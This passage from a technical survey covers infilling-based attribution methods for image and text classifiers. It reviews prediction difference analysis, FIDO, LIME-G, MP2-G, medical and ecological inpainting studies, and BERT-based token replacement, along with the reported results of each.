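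To separate these effects, they also computed maps from the raw class scores, before the network converts them to probabilities. For a photograph of an elephant, the raw-score maps for the top three classes, all types of elephant, looked much alike, but the probability maps differed, most importantly at the ears. The choice of output therefore determines whether an attribution describes the evidence for "elephant" in general or for one type of elephant over the others.

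### What the Gaussian misses

Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, point out that the Gaussian uses only the immediate surroundings, although the same small patch can mean different things in different scenes, and that it is a poor model of natural images. The formula above shows part of the reason. The expected content is a weighted sum of the border values, which can continue a gradual change in color but can't fill a gap in a face with an eye. The amount of random variation around the expected content doesn't depend on the border, so the fills vary as much in a clear sky, where almost every plausible patch is plain blue, as they do among leaves.

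The method also assumes that a patch's relation to its neighbors is the same everywhere in the image. This is reasonable for photographs but less so for brain scans, which researchers align so that each position shows roughly the same part of the brain. Zintgraf and colleagues tested the method on scans of HIV patients and healthy people, using a simple classifier that was 69.3% accurate. They found the maps slightly easier to interpret when the Gaussian also depended on the patch's position in the brain. They do not claim that these maps are medically valid.

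Zintgraf and colleagues expected more sophisticated generative models to give better results but require more computation. Chang and colleagues use inpainters that condition on the whole visible part of the image and can fill several separate holes at once.

### Sample size and variance

The number of samples needed depends on how much the classifier's output varies across plausible fills. If every likely fill gives about the same output, one sample is enough. In the film example, the outputs fall into two groups, near 0.94 and near 0.08, and their overall standard deviation is about 0.35. The average of ten samples has a standard error of about 0.11, and halving that error takes four times as many samples.

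In log-odds, this error is large. Ten draws have an 11% chance of including neither "bad" nor "dull", which gives an attribution of only about 0.3, and a 12% chance of including four or more negative words, which gives about 3.7 or higher. Estimates from small samples are also biased, because log-odds are a curved function of probability. Averaged over many repetitions, the ten-draw estimate would be about 2.4 instead of 2.55, and a one-draw estimate would be 1.85.

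Zintgraf and colleagues report no significant difference when they used more than ten samples. Zhou and Kainz consider ten samples a source of error, and found that the estimate for a single patch in one image fluctuated strongly when the sample was small. Both can be correct, because a pixel away from the edge of the image belongs to 100 overlapping patches, so its final attribution draws on 1,000 fills and much of the random error cancels out. Averaging across patches doesn't remove the bias, because the method converts to log-odds separately for each patch.

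Zhou and Kainz avoid sampling. They average the raw class scores instead of the probabilities, which in a two-class problem is the same as averaging log-odds. They then argue that the averaging can be moved back through the network, one layer at a time, to the input, where it becomes a single fill, the Gaussian's expected content for the patch. This needs one classifier run per patch instead of ten and is about ten times faster. Moving the average through a layer is exact if the layer computes weighted sums, and approximately correct for other layers if their inputs don't vary much between fills.

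Zhou and Kainz checked the approximation against the average of 500 samples at one fixed patch location in 200 images. The error for AlexNet was very close to zero in more than half of the images. This is a fairly easy test, since many 10 × 10 patches in a photograph hardly affect the prediction whatever they contain. The approximation should be worst where plausible fills lead to opposite predictions, as in the film example.

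Zhou and Kainz also compared the maps for a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit. Prediction difference analysis gave the highest importance to a large area of wall beside her, but their single-fill method did not. When they replaced the expected content with the mean of ten random samples, their method highlighted nearly the same areas as prediction difference analysis, including the wall. This suggests that the wall's high importance was mostly sampling noise, although the evidence comes from a handful of pictures.

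An average fill can also bring back the blur that infilling is meant to avoid, because the mean of many plausible patches is smoother than any one of them. It may still work well in practice. Chang and colleagues found that the average prediction of their variational autoencoder was a better fill than a random sample from it.

### The conditional average among the removal methods

In the framework of Covert and colleagues, prediction difference analysis and sliding a gray square over an image both remove one patch at a time and track the prediction for a single input. They differ only in how they remove the patch. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, go further and treat both gray-square occlusion and generative inpainting as "single-shot" versions of the same method. Covert and colleagues likewise describe a prediction from one generated fill as an estimate of the conditional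 average from a single random sample. That description fits a generator that draws at random, but an inpainter that always returns the same completion gives one fixed value, so running it again does not bring the estimate closer to the average.

Covert and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to aim for the conditional average. They consider rules that extend a classifier to make predictions from any subset of the features. Such a rule must ignore the removed features and agree with the original classifier when nothing is missing. Blurring fails the first requirement because a blurred patch still depends on the original pixels. They also require the predictions for all subsets to obey the laws of probability, given some distribution of inputs. They prove that, for any chosen distribution, only the conditional average under that distribution meets all these requirements.

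In the film example, if the four candidates are the only ways the sentence can end, their probabilities and the outputs for the four complete sentences fix the probability that "the film was ..." is positive at 0.765, which contradicts the padding token's 0.55. A constant fill is consistent with the laws of probability only under a distribution in which the fill always occurs, as if every review ended in padding. Filling with the average value, such as the mean color of the dataset, matches the conditional average if the features are independent of each other and the classifier is linear. Covert and colleagues say that these two conditions rarely hold together in practice.

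The proof concerns consistency, and a consistent prediction can still be wrong, because the classifier's errors on complete inputs carry over to the average. If the classifier is optimal, meaning it always gives the true probability of each class, the conditional average is the true probability of the class given only the visible part.

A second model can also estimate this average without a generator. It trains on randomly masked inputs, as EVAL-X does, but learns to reproduce the classifier's outputs. Covert and colleagues prove that it reaches the same average if trained perfectly. Its task is far simpler than a generator's because it never has to produce a realistic image, but its errors affect the explanation, as a generator's do.

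### Drawing fills without regard to context

A *marginal* average draws the removed content from its overall distribution, p(x_r), and ignores the rest of the input. For images, Zintgraf and colleagues (2016) copy the patch at the same location from other photographs. They give the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky, which is plausible given how common red pixels are overall but very unlikely given the blue around it. In text, choosing words by their overall frequency would often produce phrases like "the film was the". When they compared the two averages, the conditional maps were more concentrated around the object, while the marginal maps gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbors.

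Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) nevertheless argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal average is the right one. Their example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The paper explains the model with *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

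Suppose both inputs are 1. With no features known, the expected output is 0.5. Under the conditional average, learning x₂ raises the expected output to 1, because x₁ must then also be 1. Each feature therefore gets a credit of 0.25, although the model never uses x₂. Under the marginal average, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. Janzing and colleagues treat explanation as a question about cause and effect inside the model. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so they should keep their usual distribution.

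This error can't occur in leave-one-out, which keeps every other feature in place, because replacing x₂ while x₁ stays the same never changes this model's output. But leave-one-out with the conditional average gives no credit to x₁ either, because x₂ determines x₁.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the explanation's purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test favors that ranking, though, because in a linear model like this one, a feature's marginal attribution is the effect of setting it to its average.

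In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had left out but that were correlated with the ones it used. Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal average for explaining a particular model, as with the loan applicant, and the conditional average for learning about the process that produced the data.

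This advice implies that an explanation of an image classifier should use marginal fills, but these experiments used linear models, which respond predictably even to impossible combinations of inputs. A deep network might respond as erratically to a square of grass in the middle of the sky as to a gray square, so the marginal average could bring back the problem that infilling was meant to solve. The conditional average avoids this problem only if the generator is good, and there is no agreed way to estimate the conditional distribution even for tabular data. *shapiq* (2024), a software package for Shapley values, offers both averages and cites a benchmark of methods for estimating the conditional one, in which none was clearly best.

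## Infilled image regions and the saliency maps they produce

Prediction difference analysis replaces one patch at a time, so, like other leave-one-out methods, it can miss evidence that appears twice. Chang and colleagues instead search for a set of pixels at once, which may form several separate regions. They call the method FIDO because an inpainter fills in the dropped-out region.

Dabkowski and Gal set out two possible goals for the search in 2017. The *deletion objective* is to find the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score. The *preservation objective* is to find the smallest region that maintains the class score when everything else is replaced. FIDO works with both, but Chang and colleagues use preservation in their main experiments.

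### How FIDO finds a mask

FIDO's mask z has a 1 for each pixel that stays and a 0 for each pixel that the inpainter replaces. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible masks, far too many to try. FIDO therefore learns a probability θ for each pixel, which is the chance that the pixel stays. With the preservation objective, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set every θ to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of random masks, deciding separately for each pixel whether it stays.
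3. For each mask, have the inpainter fill the missing pixels based on the visible ones.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images and compute the loss, which is −(log-odds of the class) + λ · (number of pixels kept).
5. Adjust every θ in the direction that reduces the average loss.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 batches. The final values of θ are the saliency map.

The constant λ sets the price of a kept pixel. At the usual value of 0.001, keeping another thousand entries of the mask is worthwhile only if it raises the log-odds by at least one unit. (The published formula charges for replaced pixels instead. With the paper's own definition of the mask, that would make keeping the entire image the best solution.)

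Step 5 needs the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss changes when θ changes slightly. With masks of zeros and ones there is usually no change at all, because a slightly higher θ produces the same mask. FIDO gets around this with a relaxed mask:

z = σ( [ln(θ/(1 − θ)) + ln(v/(1 − v))] / t )

Here v is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and t is a temperature, set to 0.1. If θ is 0.5 and v is 0.6, z is 0.983, and raising θ to 0.55 raises z to 0.998. The values of z are usually close to 0 or 1, as in a real mask, but they now change with θ. This introduces a small bias into the gradient.

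Chang and colleagues learn θ on a 56 × 56 grid, enlarge it to the size of the image, and add a penalty for differences between neighboring cells. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps, probably because the gradient was too noisy. One explanation takes about a minute on a single graphics processor.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats FIDO as a borderline case, on the grounds that it generates counterfactual images and doesn't score individual features. FIDO does return a number, θ, for every pixel, but a θ of 0.9 means that the search has nearly settled on keeping the pixel, not that the pixel contributed 0.9 to the prediction. A low θ is also ambiguous, since the search drops both irrelevant pixels and pixels that count against the class.

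### Mixed results on 50,000 photographs

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ResNet as the classifier. Their strongest inpainter is a contextual-attention GAN (DeepFill-v1) that can copy texture from similar patches elsewhere in the image. Both of their tests use the smallest box that contains every pixel with θ above 0.5.

*Localization error* is the share of images where this box fails to match the annotators' box. A match requires the area the boxes share to be more than half of the area they cover together. The *saliency metric*, also from Dabkowski and Gal, crops the image to the box, enlarges the crop and classifies it:

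saliency metric = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the box's share of the image area and p is the classifier's probability of the class for the crop. A small box whose crop the classifier still recognizes gets a low score, and lower is better on both tests.

| Fill used by FIDO | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean color | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
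| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual-attention GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Infilling with the GAN gives by far the best saliency metric but the worst localization error. Its saliency metric is better than that of the annotators' own boxes (0.392). Its localization error is higher than the 46.9% from a fixed box in the middle of every image, and close to the 59.7% from a box around the entire image. Of the fills, an average of nearby pixels, which uses no learned model, gives the lowest localization error.

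Chang and colleagues did not expect their maps to match the annotators' boxes, because FIDO keeps as few pixels as it can and some of those pixels belong to the object's surroundings. For a photograph of a tench (a fish), the map includes part of the net around it. In a separate check of 1,971 images, the GAN version placed the smallest share of its salient area outside the annotators' boxes, so many of its maps may lie on the object but cover only part of it. A tight box around a bird's head scores well on a test that shows the classifier only the crop, but poorly on one that compares it with an annotator's box around the whole bird.

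FIDO differs from earlier work in both its search and its fill, so the researchers tested the two changes separately on 1,000 images. They compared it with *meaningful perturbation*, a 2017 method by Fong and Vedaldi that adjusts a single soft mask, where a value of 0.5 mixes the original pixel and the filler equally. An inpainter needs a mask that specifies which pixels are missing, so the researchers applied a threshold to the soft mask before passing it to the GAN.

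| Search | Fill | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mask | Blur | 61.3% | 1.097 |
| Soft mask | Noise | 55.0% | 0.912 |
| Soft mask, threshold 0.3 | GAN | 79.1% | 0.535 |
| Soft mask, threshold 0.4 | GAN | 57.5% | 0.595 |
| FIDO | Blur | 48.7% | 0.763 |
| FIDO | Noise | 53.3% | 0.784 |
| FIDO | GAN | 52.1% | −0.092 |

Only the combination of FIDO's search and the GAN brings the saliency metric below zero. FIDO's search improves results on both tests even with blur or noise as the infill. The GAN improves the soft mask's saliency metric at some thresholds and worsens it at others, where the score is as high as 1.426. These worse scores may come from forcing a threshold on a method that was never meant to separate kept pixels cleanly from missing ones.

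### An inpainter in three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen kept existing methods and only replaced the filler with DeepFill-v1, adding a "G" to each name. SP-G slides a patch across the image, as in the freight car example, and the inpainter generates new content at every position. LIME-G uses the same random sets of superpixels as LIME but fills them with generated content instead of gray.

In preliminary experiments, adding an inpainter to meaningful perturbation did not improve the maps, and the researchers blamed the method's many settings. They first redesigned it without a generator. The new version, MP2, starts with an intact image and a mask of 28 × 28 cells. At each step it blurs the two cells where the gradient is largest, and it stops when the class probability falls to chance. This removes four settings, including the penalties on the mask's size and roughness. MP2-G follows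 the same steps but infills the cells instead of blurring them.

They tested the methods on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and 2,000 scenes from a collection named Places365. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Localization error, ImageNet | Deletion metric, ImageNet | Deletion metric, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, gray (SP) | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.2560 |
| SP-G | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.1944 |
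| LIME, gray | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1919 |
| LIME-G | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1582 |
| Meaningful perturbation, blur | 29.35% | 0.1654 | 0.2014 |
| MP2, blur | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 |
| MP2-G | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 |
| FIDO with the GAN | 27.9% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 |

Infilling lowers the localization error slightly in all three pairs. MP2-G's error is 0.37 points lower than MP2's, a difference of about seven photographs out of 2,000. The redesign without a generator had already cut the error by almost five points. SP-G improves by about three points, to roughly the 39.7% error of a box around the whole image. FIDO's error is far lower here than in its own paper because Agarwal and Nguyen use only correctly classified images and choose the best threshold for each method on separate images.

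The deletion scores are stronger evidence for infilling. The infilled version of each method scores better than the original, even though the test replaces pixels with gray, which should favor maps made with gray. LIME-G has the lowest (best) score on both datasets, although the paper's text says that MP2-G outperformed all the others. On the saliency metric, SP-G and MP2-G scored better than their originals, while LIME-G scored about the same as LIME.

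### Why the maps change

Agarwal and Nguyen traced the difference to the altered images. In one photograph of a nail, they slid a 53 × 53 patch along a row of pixels. With a gray patch, the probability of "nail" began to fall while the patch was still far from the nail. With infilled patches, it stayed fairly steady until the patch reached the nail. Across 1,000 photographs, patches outside the object's bounding box changed the probability by an average of 0.09 with gray and 0.04 with infilling. Saliency maps made with gray patches therefore tend to show a large blob around the object.

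For LIME, they collected 100,000 altered images made from 200 photographs. The classifier's predictions for the infilled images were spread almost evenly over the classes, but it assigned about 20.5% of the gray images to three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods", a fungus. Jain and colleagues found this bias, called missingness bias, with blacked-out patches. It affects LIME because when nearly every gray copy gets a probability near zero, the copies contain almost no information about which superpixels matter, and LIME fits its weights to noise. In a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, the infilled copies kept a high probability except when the dog's eye was missing, and LIME-G consistently highlighted the eye.

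The jigsaw result is good evidence that gray fills distort LIME's explanations. The change from 0.09 to 0.04 is harder to interpret. Part of the 0.09 must be the classifier's reaction to the gray square, but an inpainter also replaces masked sky with sky and masked rails with rails, so even a classifier that relied on the rails would react less to infilled patches. Localization scores can't distinguish these two explanations, because any map that concentrates on the object scores well.

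### Stability

An explanation that changes with the random seed or an arbitrary setting is hard to trust. Agarwal and Nguyen varied one setting at a time for 1,000 photographs per dataset and compared the resulting maps. They varied the patch size from 5 to 53 pixels for the sliding patch, the random sample of 500 altered copies for LIME, and the resolution of the mask for MP2. Their measures include structural similarity, which compares local patterns, and the rank correlation of the attributions. Both equal 1 for identical maps. Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, give these averages for ImageNet:

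| Method | Structural similarity, original | Structural similarity, infilled | Rank correlation, original | Rank correlation, infilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.698 | 0.781 | 0.404 | 0.317 |
| LIME, 50 superpixels | 0.553 | 0.647 | 0.573 | 0.667 |
| LIME, 150 superpixels | 0.163 | 0.371 | 0.155 | 0.379 |
| MP2 | 0.476 | 0.479 | 0.522 | 0.698 |

Infilling helps LIME most when it has the least data for its task, with each image split into 150 superpixels but still only 500 copies of each image. The sliding patch is the exception, as its rank correlation is lower with infilling on both datasets. The researchers call the sliding patch versions with and without infilling "on par" because the scores vary widely between images.

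LIME-G was more stable than LIME mainly on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, and less stable on birds and medium-sized objects. In some of the less stable cases, the model still gave all the infilled copies a high probability, so LIME had almost no differences to fit. Gray masking can cause the same problem by making all the probabilities low.

A newer test suggests the opposite. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compared LIME, LIME-G and their own version, LILI, which uses a more recent inpainter, LaMa. They ran each method ten times on 100 photographs and measured how well the runs agreed on the ranking of the top ten superpixels, where 1 means perfect agreement. Plain LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723.

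Several differences in procedure could explain the disagreement. Lindl and colleagues used LIME's default of 1,000 copies instead of 500, and a different classifier and agreement measure. Their LIME also filled each missing superpixel with its own average color, which disturbs a photograph less than a uniform gray. They also suggest that infilling can reduce stability because the same superpixel gets different content from one copy to the next. LIME always gives a missing superpixel the same color, but an inpainter's fill depends on which other superpixels are missing.

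They also measured how close the altered images were to real ones, using the Fréchet inception distance. This compares the averages and covariances of a network's internal features for two sets of images. The network was an Inception-v3, the same type as the classifier they were explaining, so the result says something about how unusual the images are for such a classifier. Lower is closer:

- LaMa: 6.7
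- each superpixel's average color: 30.5
- DeepFill: 56.5

DeepFill's images were further from real photographs than LIME's flat patches, at least in the version that Lindl and colleagues used, a reimplementation in another software library. A low distance doesn't prove that the object was removed, because a fill that restores it also looks real. LaMa restored three rose hips whose edges stuck out from under the mask. When the researchers widened the mask by eight pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

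With masks widened by three pixels, the average saliency metric was −1.816 for LILI, −1.625 for LIME and −1.699 for LIME-G. These averages come from 100 photographs, and the middle half of LILI's scores spans more than one unit, so LILI's advantage is modest.

### Preserving or deleting

Chang and colleagues tried both the deletion and preservation objectives and found more stray specks in the deletion maps, especially with the mean color as fill. They attribute the specks to deletion being too easy. An altered image can lower the probability of one class by raising that of any of the other 999, and small, meaningless changes can do this, as in adversarial examples. Maintaining the probability of a particular class by accident is much harder, so they chose preservation.

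Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion over preservation because deletion better suits their inpainter, DeepFill, which was trained to fill holes in mostly complete photographs. Preservation keeps only a small part of the object, so DeepFill has to generate nearly everything else. When they used it to fill in the backgrounds around birds, it added feathers and beaks. With deletion, DeepFill extends the background over the object, which is much closer to its training.

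They take MP2-G's better scores as confirmation that deletion is the right objective. But FIDO and MP2-G also differ in how they search, how they build up the mask and when they stop. Even with plain blur, MP2 already beats FIDO on localization error (24.4% against 27.9%) and on both deletion scores, so the comparison can't show how much of MP2-G's lead comes from the objective. A fair test would run the same search and inpainter with both objectives. Chang and colleagues ran a version of this test, and preservation did better when the results were judged by eye.

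The preservation and deletion objectives also measure different things, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do for text. In a photograph of two similar dogs, one dog's face may be enough to maintain the class score, so a preservation map can omit the second dog, while a deletion map has to cover both. Neither map is wrong, but finding everything the classifier could have used requires the deletion map.

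A preserved region is also sufficient only with a particular fill. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a preservation method that uses no generator and places the kept pixels on a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. For a spaniel, the kept pixels give a class probability of 0.93 on the blurred copy but 0.34 on gray. For a coucal, a bird, the figures are 1.00 and 0.26. The blur supplies coarse shapes and colors, so the mask doesn't need to include them. An inpainter that draws a likely background could do the same.

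Newer generators still have difficulty filling large holes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) masks at most half the image because Stable Diffusion, an image generator, often adds a whole new object when the mask is larger. It also masks patches of 16 × 16 pixels, since the generator fills isolated missing pixels poorly. Both limits would be a problem for FIDO, which starts by dropping a random half of its fine grid and ends by replacing most of the image.

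### Healthy tissue as the fill

Infilling has a clear purpose in medical imaging, where doctors want to know whether a classifier would still report disease if the suspicious area were healthy. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) used this idea in a deletion method for mammograms, described in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*. It searches for a small, smooth region whose replacement makes a classifier stop reporting a mass. They chose deletion partly to avoid inpainting large areas that don't affect the classifier.

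Training the inpainter only on healthy scans changes what the explanation estimates. The inpainter always fills the hole with healthy tissue, so the attribution compares the actual content with a healthy version. An inpainter trained on all scans would sometimes fill in diseased tissue, in proportion to how likely disease is given the surroundings, and the comparison would then be with an average over everything plausible. Comparing with healthy tissue is probably more useful for diagnosis.

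The researchers tested the inpainter by running the classifier on inpainted scans. On the original scans, the classifier had an AUC of 0.89, meaning it gave a random scan with a mass a higher score than a random healthy scan 89% of the time. Filling random holes in healthy tissue lowered the AUC only to 0.88, so the inpainter rarely created false alarms. Filling holes in masses lowered it to 0.83. The AUC would have fallen to around 0.5 if the fills had removed all the evidence of disease, so either the holes covered only parts of the masses, or signs of disease remained in the fill or elsewhere in the scan.

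On 334 test scans with masses, the centers of the highlighted regions were 137 pixels on average from the centers of the expert-marked masses. The scans measure 576 × 448 pixels, so this is imprecise. The distance was 163 to 166 pixels for a gradient-based map and 144 to 200 for a *class activation map* (based on the network's internal activity), depending on how much of the map the researchers kept. Their own method's distance rose to 163 pixels without the terms that favor small, smooth regions, so much of the improvement depends on those terms. Major and colleagues did not compare their inpainter with gray, blur or noise, which they consider unsuitable for medical images, so we can't tell from the study how much the healthy fill contributed.

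In a follow-up, *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020), Lenis, Major and colleagues replaced the per-image search with a trained network that produces the saliency map in a single pass.

### Removing seals from drone photographs

Stable Diffusion is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image appears. Its inpainting version fills the masked region with content that fits the visible part of the picture. It also follows a written prompt, and a negative prompt can list things to avoid.

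In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used inpainting to examine a detector that finds harbor seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. The detector draws boxes around seals and gives each box a confidence score. A segmentation model then traced the outline of each seal. The experiments used the 44 of 76 test images that had a detection with a confidence of at least 0.40.

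The researchers chose among four inpainters by looking at the results. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, and SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, was inconsistent. LaMa did poorly here despite scoring well on ImageNet, which suggests that an inpainter has to be chosen separately for each kind of image.

They made three kinds of edits:

- **Removal.** They replaced the seals with ice or water. The detector found nothing in 36 of the 44 edited images (82%).
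- **Replacement.** They asked for boats instead of seals. Only 20 images got a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in ten of these. In the other 24, the seal disappeared but no boat took its place.
- **New backgrounds.** They placed the original seals in 15 generated settings, including a desert, an office and a city, for a total of 660 images. Detections disappeared in 42 of them (6.4%). The beach was the hardest setting, at 31.8%.

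The paper gives a mean confidence of 0.108 for the eight images where detections survived removal. This can't be right, because only detections with a confidence of at least 0.40 counted. The number fits an average over all 44 images, with zeros for the 36 without a detection. In that case, the detector still found a seal in the other eight with fairly high confidence, about 0.59 on average.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude from the boats that the detector confuses some textures and outlines of boats with those of seals, but their own counts weaken this conclusion. The detector found no seal in 26 of the 44 replacement images. Ten of those 26 contained a plausible boat, so the other 16 had none. Since 24 of the 44 images had no boat, the detector still reported seals in eight of them, or a third, compared with half of the 20 images with boats. With so few images, the boats may explain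 little of the difference.

The background result has a similar problem. The researchers counted a detection as lost only if the detector found nothing anywhere in the image. In some settings, such as the clouds and the photography studio, the detector also labeled parts of the background as seals. If it missed the real seal but labeled a cloud as one, the image counted as unchanged, so the 6.4% figure may be too low.

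The removal test supports the limited conclusion that the detector usually needs something inside the seal's outline. The researchers also claim that it relies on fine details of the seal's shape, but removing the whole animal can't separate the effect of its shape from the effects of its color and texture. They propose infilling the head or neck alone as future work. They didn't repeat the edits with gray or blur, which would have shown whether realistic fills changed the conclusions. Small differences in the fill sometimes mattered. With two similar-looking edits of one scene, the detector found nothing in one and a seal with confidence 0.45 in the other.

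### Whole objects and steered fills

Two papers from 2026 use similar edits to explain vision-language models, which take an image and produce text. Both start with a list of objects and remove them one at a time, applying leave-one-out to objects instead of patches.

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, measure how much a model's description of a scene changes when an object is missing. They generate five descriptions of the original and five of the edited image, convert each into a vector that represents its meaning, and compute

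importance of an object = 1 − average similarity over the 25 pairs

Coloring each object's outline by its score gives a saliency map made of whole objects. The method doesn't need access to a model's internals or probabilities. The researchers edited 307 scenes with Nano Banana 2, a commercial image editor, to produce 1,306 versions, each with one object removed. They didn't remove backgrounds or anything that covered more than 30% of the picture, because the editor tended to invent content when filling large holes. Fourteen people checked whether the objects were gone.

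Wen and colleagues then collected descriptions of the same images from 227 people. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the 19 models agreed with people in 57% to 65%. The models gave more weight than people did to large, central and visually striking objects and less to the presence of people. Comparing models with humans on identical edits helps because a flaw in an edit affects both, though not necessarily equally. The researchers report that further checks rule out inpainting artifacts as the cause of the gap.

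*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) looks for the regions that determine a model's answer to a question about an image. A segmentation model proposes about seven regions per image, and Stable Diffusion 2 replaces each in turn. The region whose replacement most reduces the model's confidence in the correct answer joins the explanation, and the search continues until no remaining replacement reduces it further. The search runs separately on two models, and the final label is the area selected for both. Of 5,000 questions, 2,019 yielded a region whose replacement lowered both models' confidence enough.

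Their prompts make the fill very different from a conditional average. A model receives the image with the region masked, the question and the correct answer, and lists things that should or shouldn't appear to make that answer false. If the question is whether there is a cup on the table, the prompt might ask for a bare table or a book. The resulting score measures whether a region *can* overturn the answer when the fill is chosen to do so. An ordinary patch of wall could get a high score if the question was how many cups there were and the generator painted a second cup there. The prompts of Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also steer the fill, but less strongly, by asking for a natural background.

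Jojic and colleagues mainly want labels for training other models, and they judge the labels by how much training on them improves accuracy. Their labels gave more consistent gains than boxes from three other automatic sources. This comparison shows that the labels are useful for training, but it doesn't test whether the original models relied on those regions.

### Running costs

The time an explanation takes depends mostly on the number of fills. Lindl and colleagues timed LIME with its default settings on one graphics processor, and an explanation took 4.4 seconds with average colors, 8.7 with DeepFill and 12.1 with LaMa. At these speeds, the two- to threefold slowdown from infilling is acceptable for most purposes.

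Diffusion models are much slower. In the seal study, removal took about 3 seconds per image with box masks and 4.5 seconds with traced outlines. At 3 seconds per fill, LIME's 1,000 copies would take 50 minutes, and the sliding patch's 4,356 positions would take more than three and a half hours. FIDO's 300 batches of at least four masks would take about an hour instead of a minute. Removing five objects from a scene takes only 15 seconds, which helps explain why the diffusion-based work removes whole objects. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend reserving such explanations for validating models, studying failures and expert review.

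## Replaced text tokens and the rationales they produce

A diffusion model can take seconds to produce a single fill, while a masked language model rates every candidate for a gap in one run. Kim and colleagues use this in *input marginalization*. To explain a classifier's prediction for a sentence, the method repeats these steps for each token:

1. Replace the token with the mask token and run BERT, which gives a probability for each of its 30,522 candidates.
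2. Drop every candidate with a probability of 0.00001 or less.
3. Insert each remaining candidate into the sentence and run the classifier.
4. Average the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities. Dividing by the sum of the remaining probabilities makes up for the dropped candidates.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output. The difference is the token's attribution.

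The cut-off in step 2 leaves 791 candidates on average, and the resulting attributions correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. A cut-off of 0.001 leaves only 33 candidates on average and still gives a correlation of 0.9928. Always keeping the 100 most likely candidates takes more classifier runs than the 0.001 cut-off and gives a lower correlation, 0.9823, because some gaps have one plausible fill and others have hundreds. Even with 791 candidates per token, a 20-token sentence takes about 15,800 classifier runs, compared with 20 for deleting each token in turn.

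Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefit of using BERT's candidates instead of padding with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers this to 0.890, a large drop for a comma (2.5 units in log-odds). Replacing it with "a", one of BERT's candidates, lowers it only to 0.977. Another candidate, "not", lowers it to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it reduces the weighted average by about 0.001.

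The method extends to two tokens, i and j, whose joint contribution may differ from the sum of their separate ones. This requires the probability of each pair of candidates, which BERT can supply in two stages:

p(x_i, x_j | rest) = p(x_j | rest) · p(x_i | rest, x_j)

The first factor comes from running BERT on the sentence with both tokens masked. The second comes from running it again with a candidate in position j and only position i masked. The two tokens don't have to be adjacent. The full sum has about 932 million pairs. If the cut-off left 791 candidates for each position, about 626,000 pairs would still remain, each needing a classifier run.

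### Sampling the replacements

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) presents a similar method called OLM. For each word, OLM draws 100 replacements from BERT, averages the classifier's probabilities over these replacements, and subtracts the average from the original probability, without converting to log-odds.

Deleting words to explain a prediction can mislead if the classifier treats ungrammatical text as a sign of negative sentiment. Deleting any word from "It's a masterpiece" would make such a classifier predict "negative", so every word would seem to support the positive prediction. In a negative review, deleting a word would not change the prediction, so no word would seem to matter.

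The main example for OLM is the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which the classifier correctly labels negative. OLM gives "forced" a high attribution, while deletion, the unknown token and three gradient-based methods do not. BERT's replacements for "forced" include "familiar" and "cold", which leave the prediction negative, and "warm", which lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.0007. Deleting "forced" leaves the criticism in "condescending" intact, so deletion doesn't show that a positive word in that position would have outweighed it.

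OLM's companion measure, OLM-S, is the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs over the replacements. It measures how much the output varies with the word in that position, and it doesn't depend on the original word.

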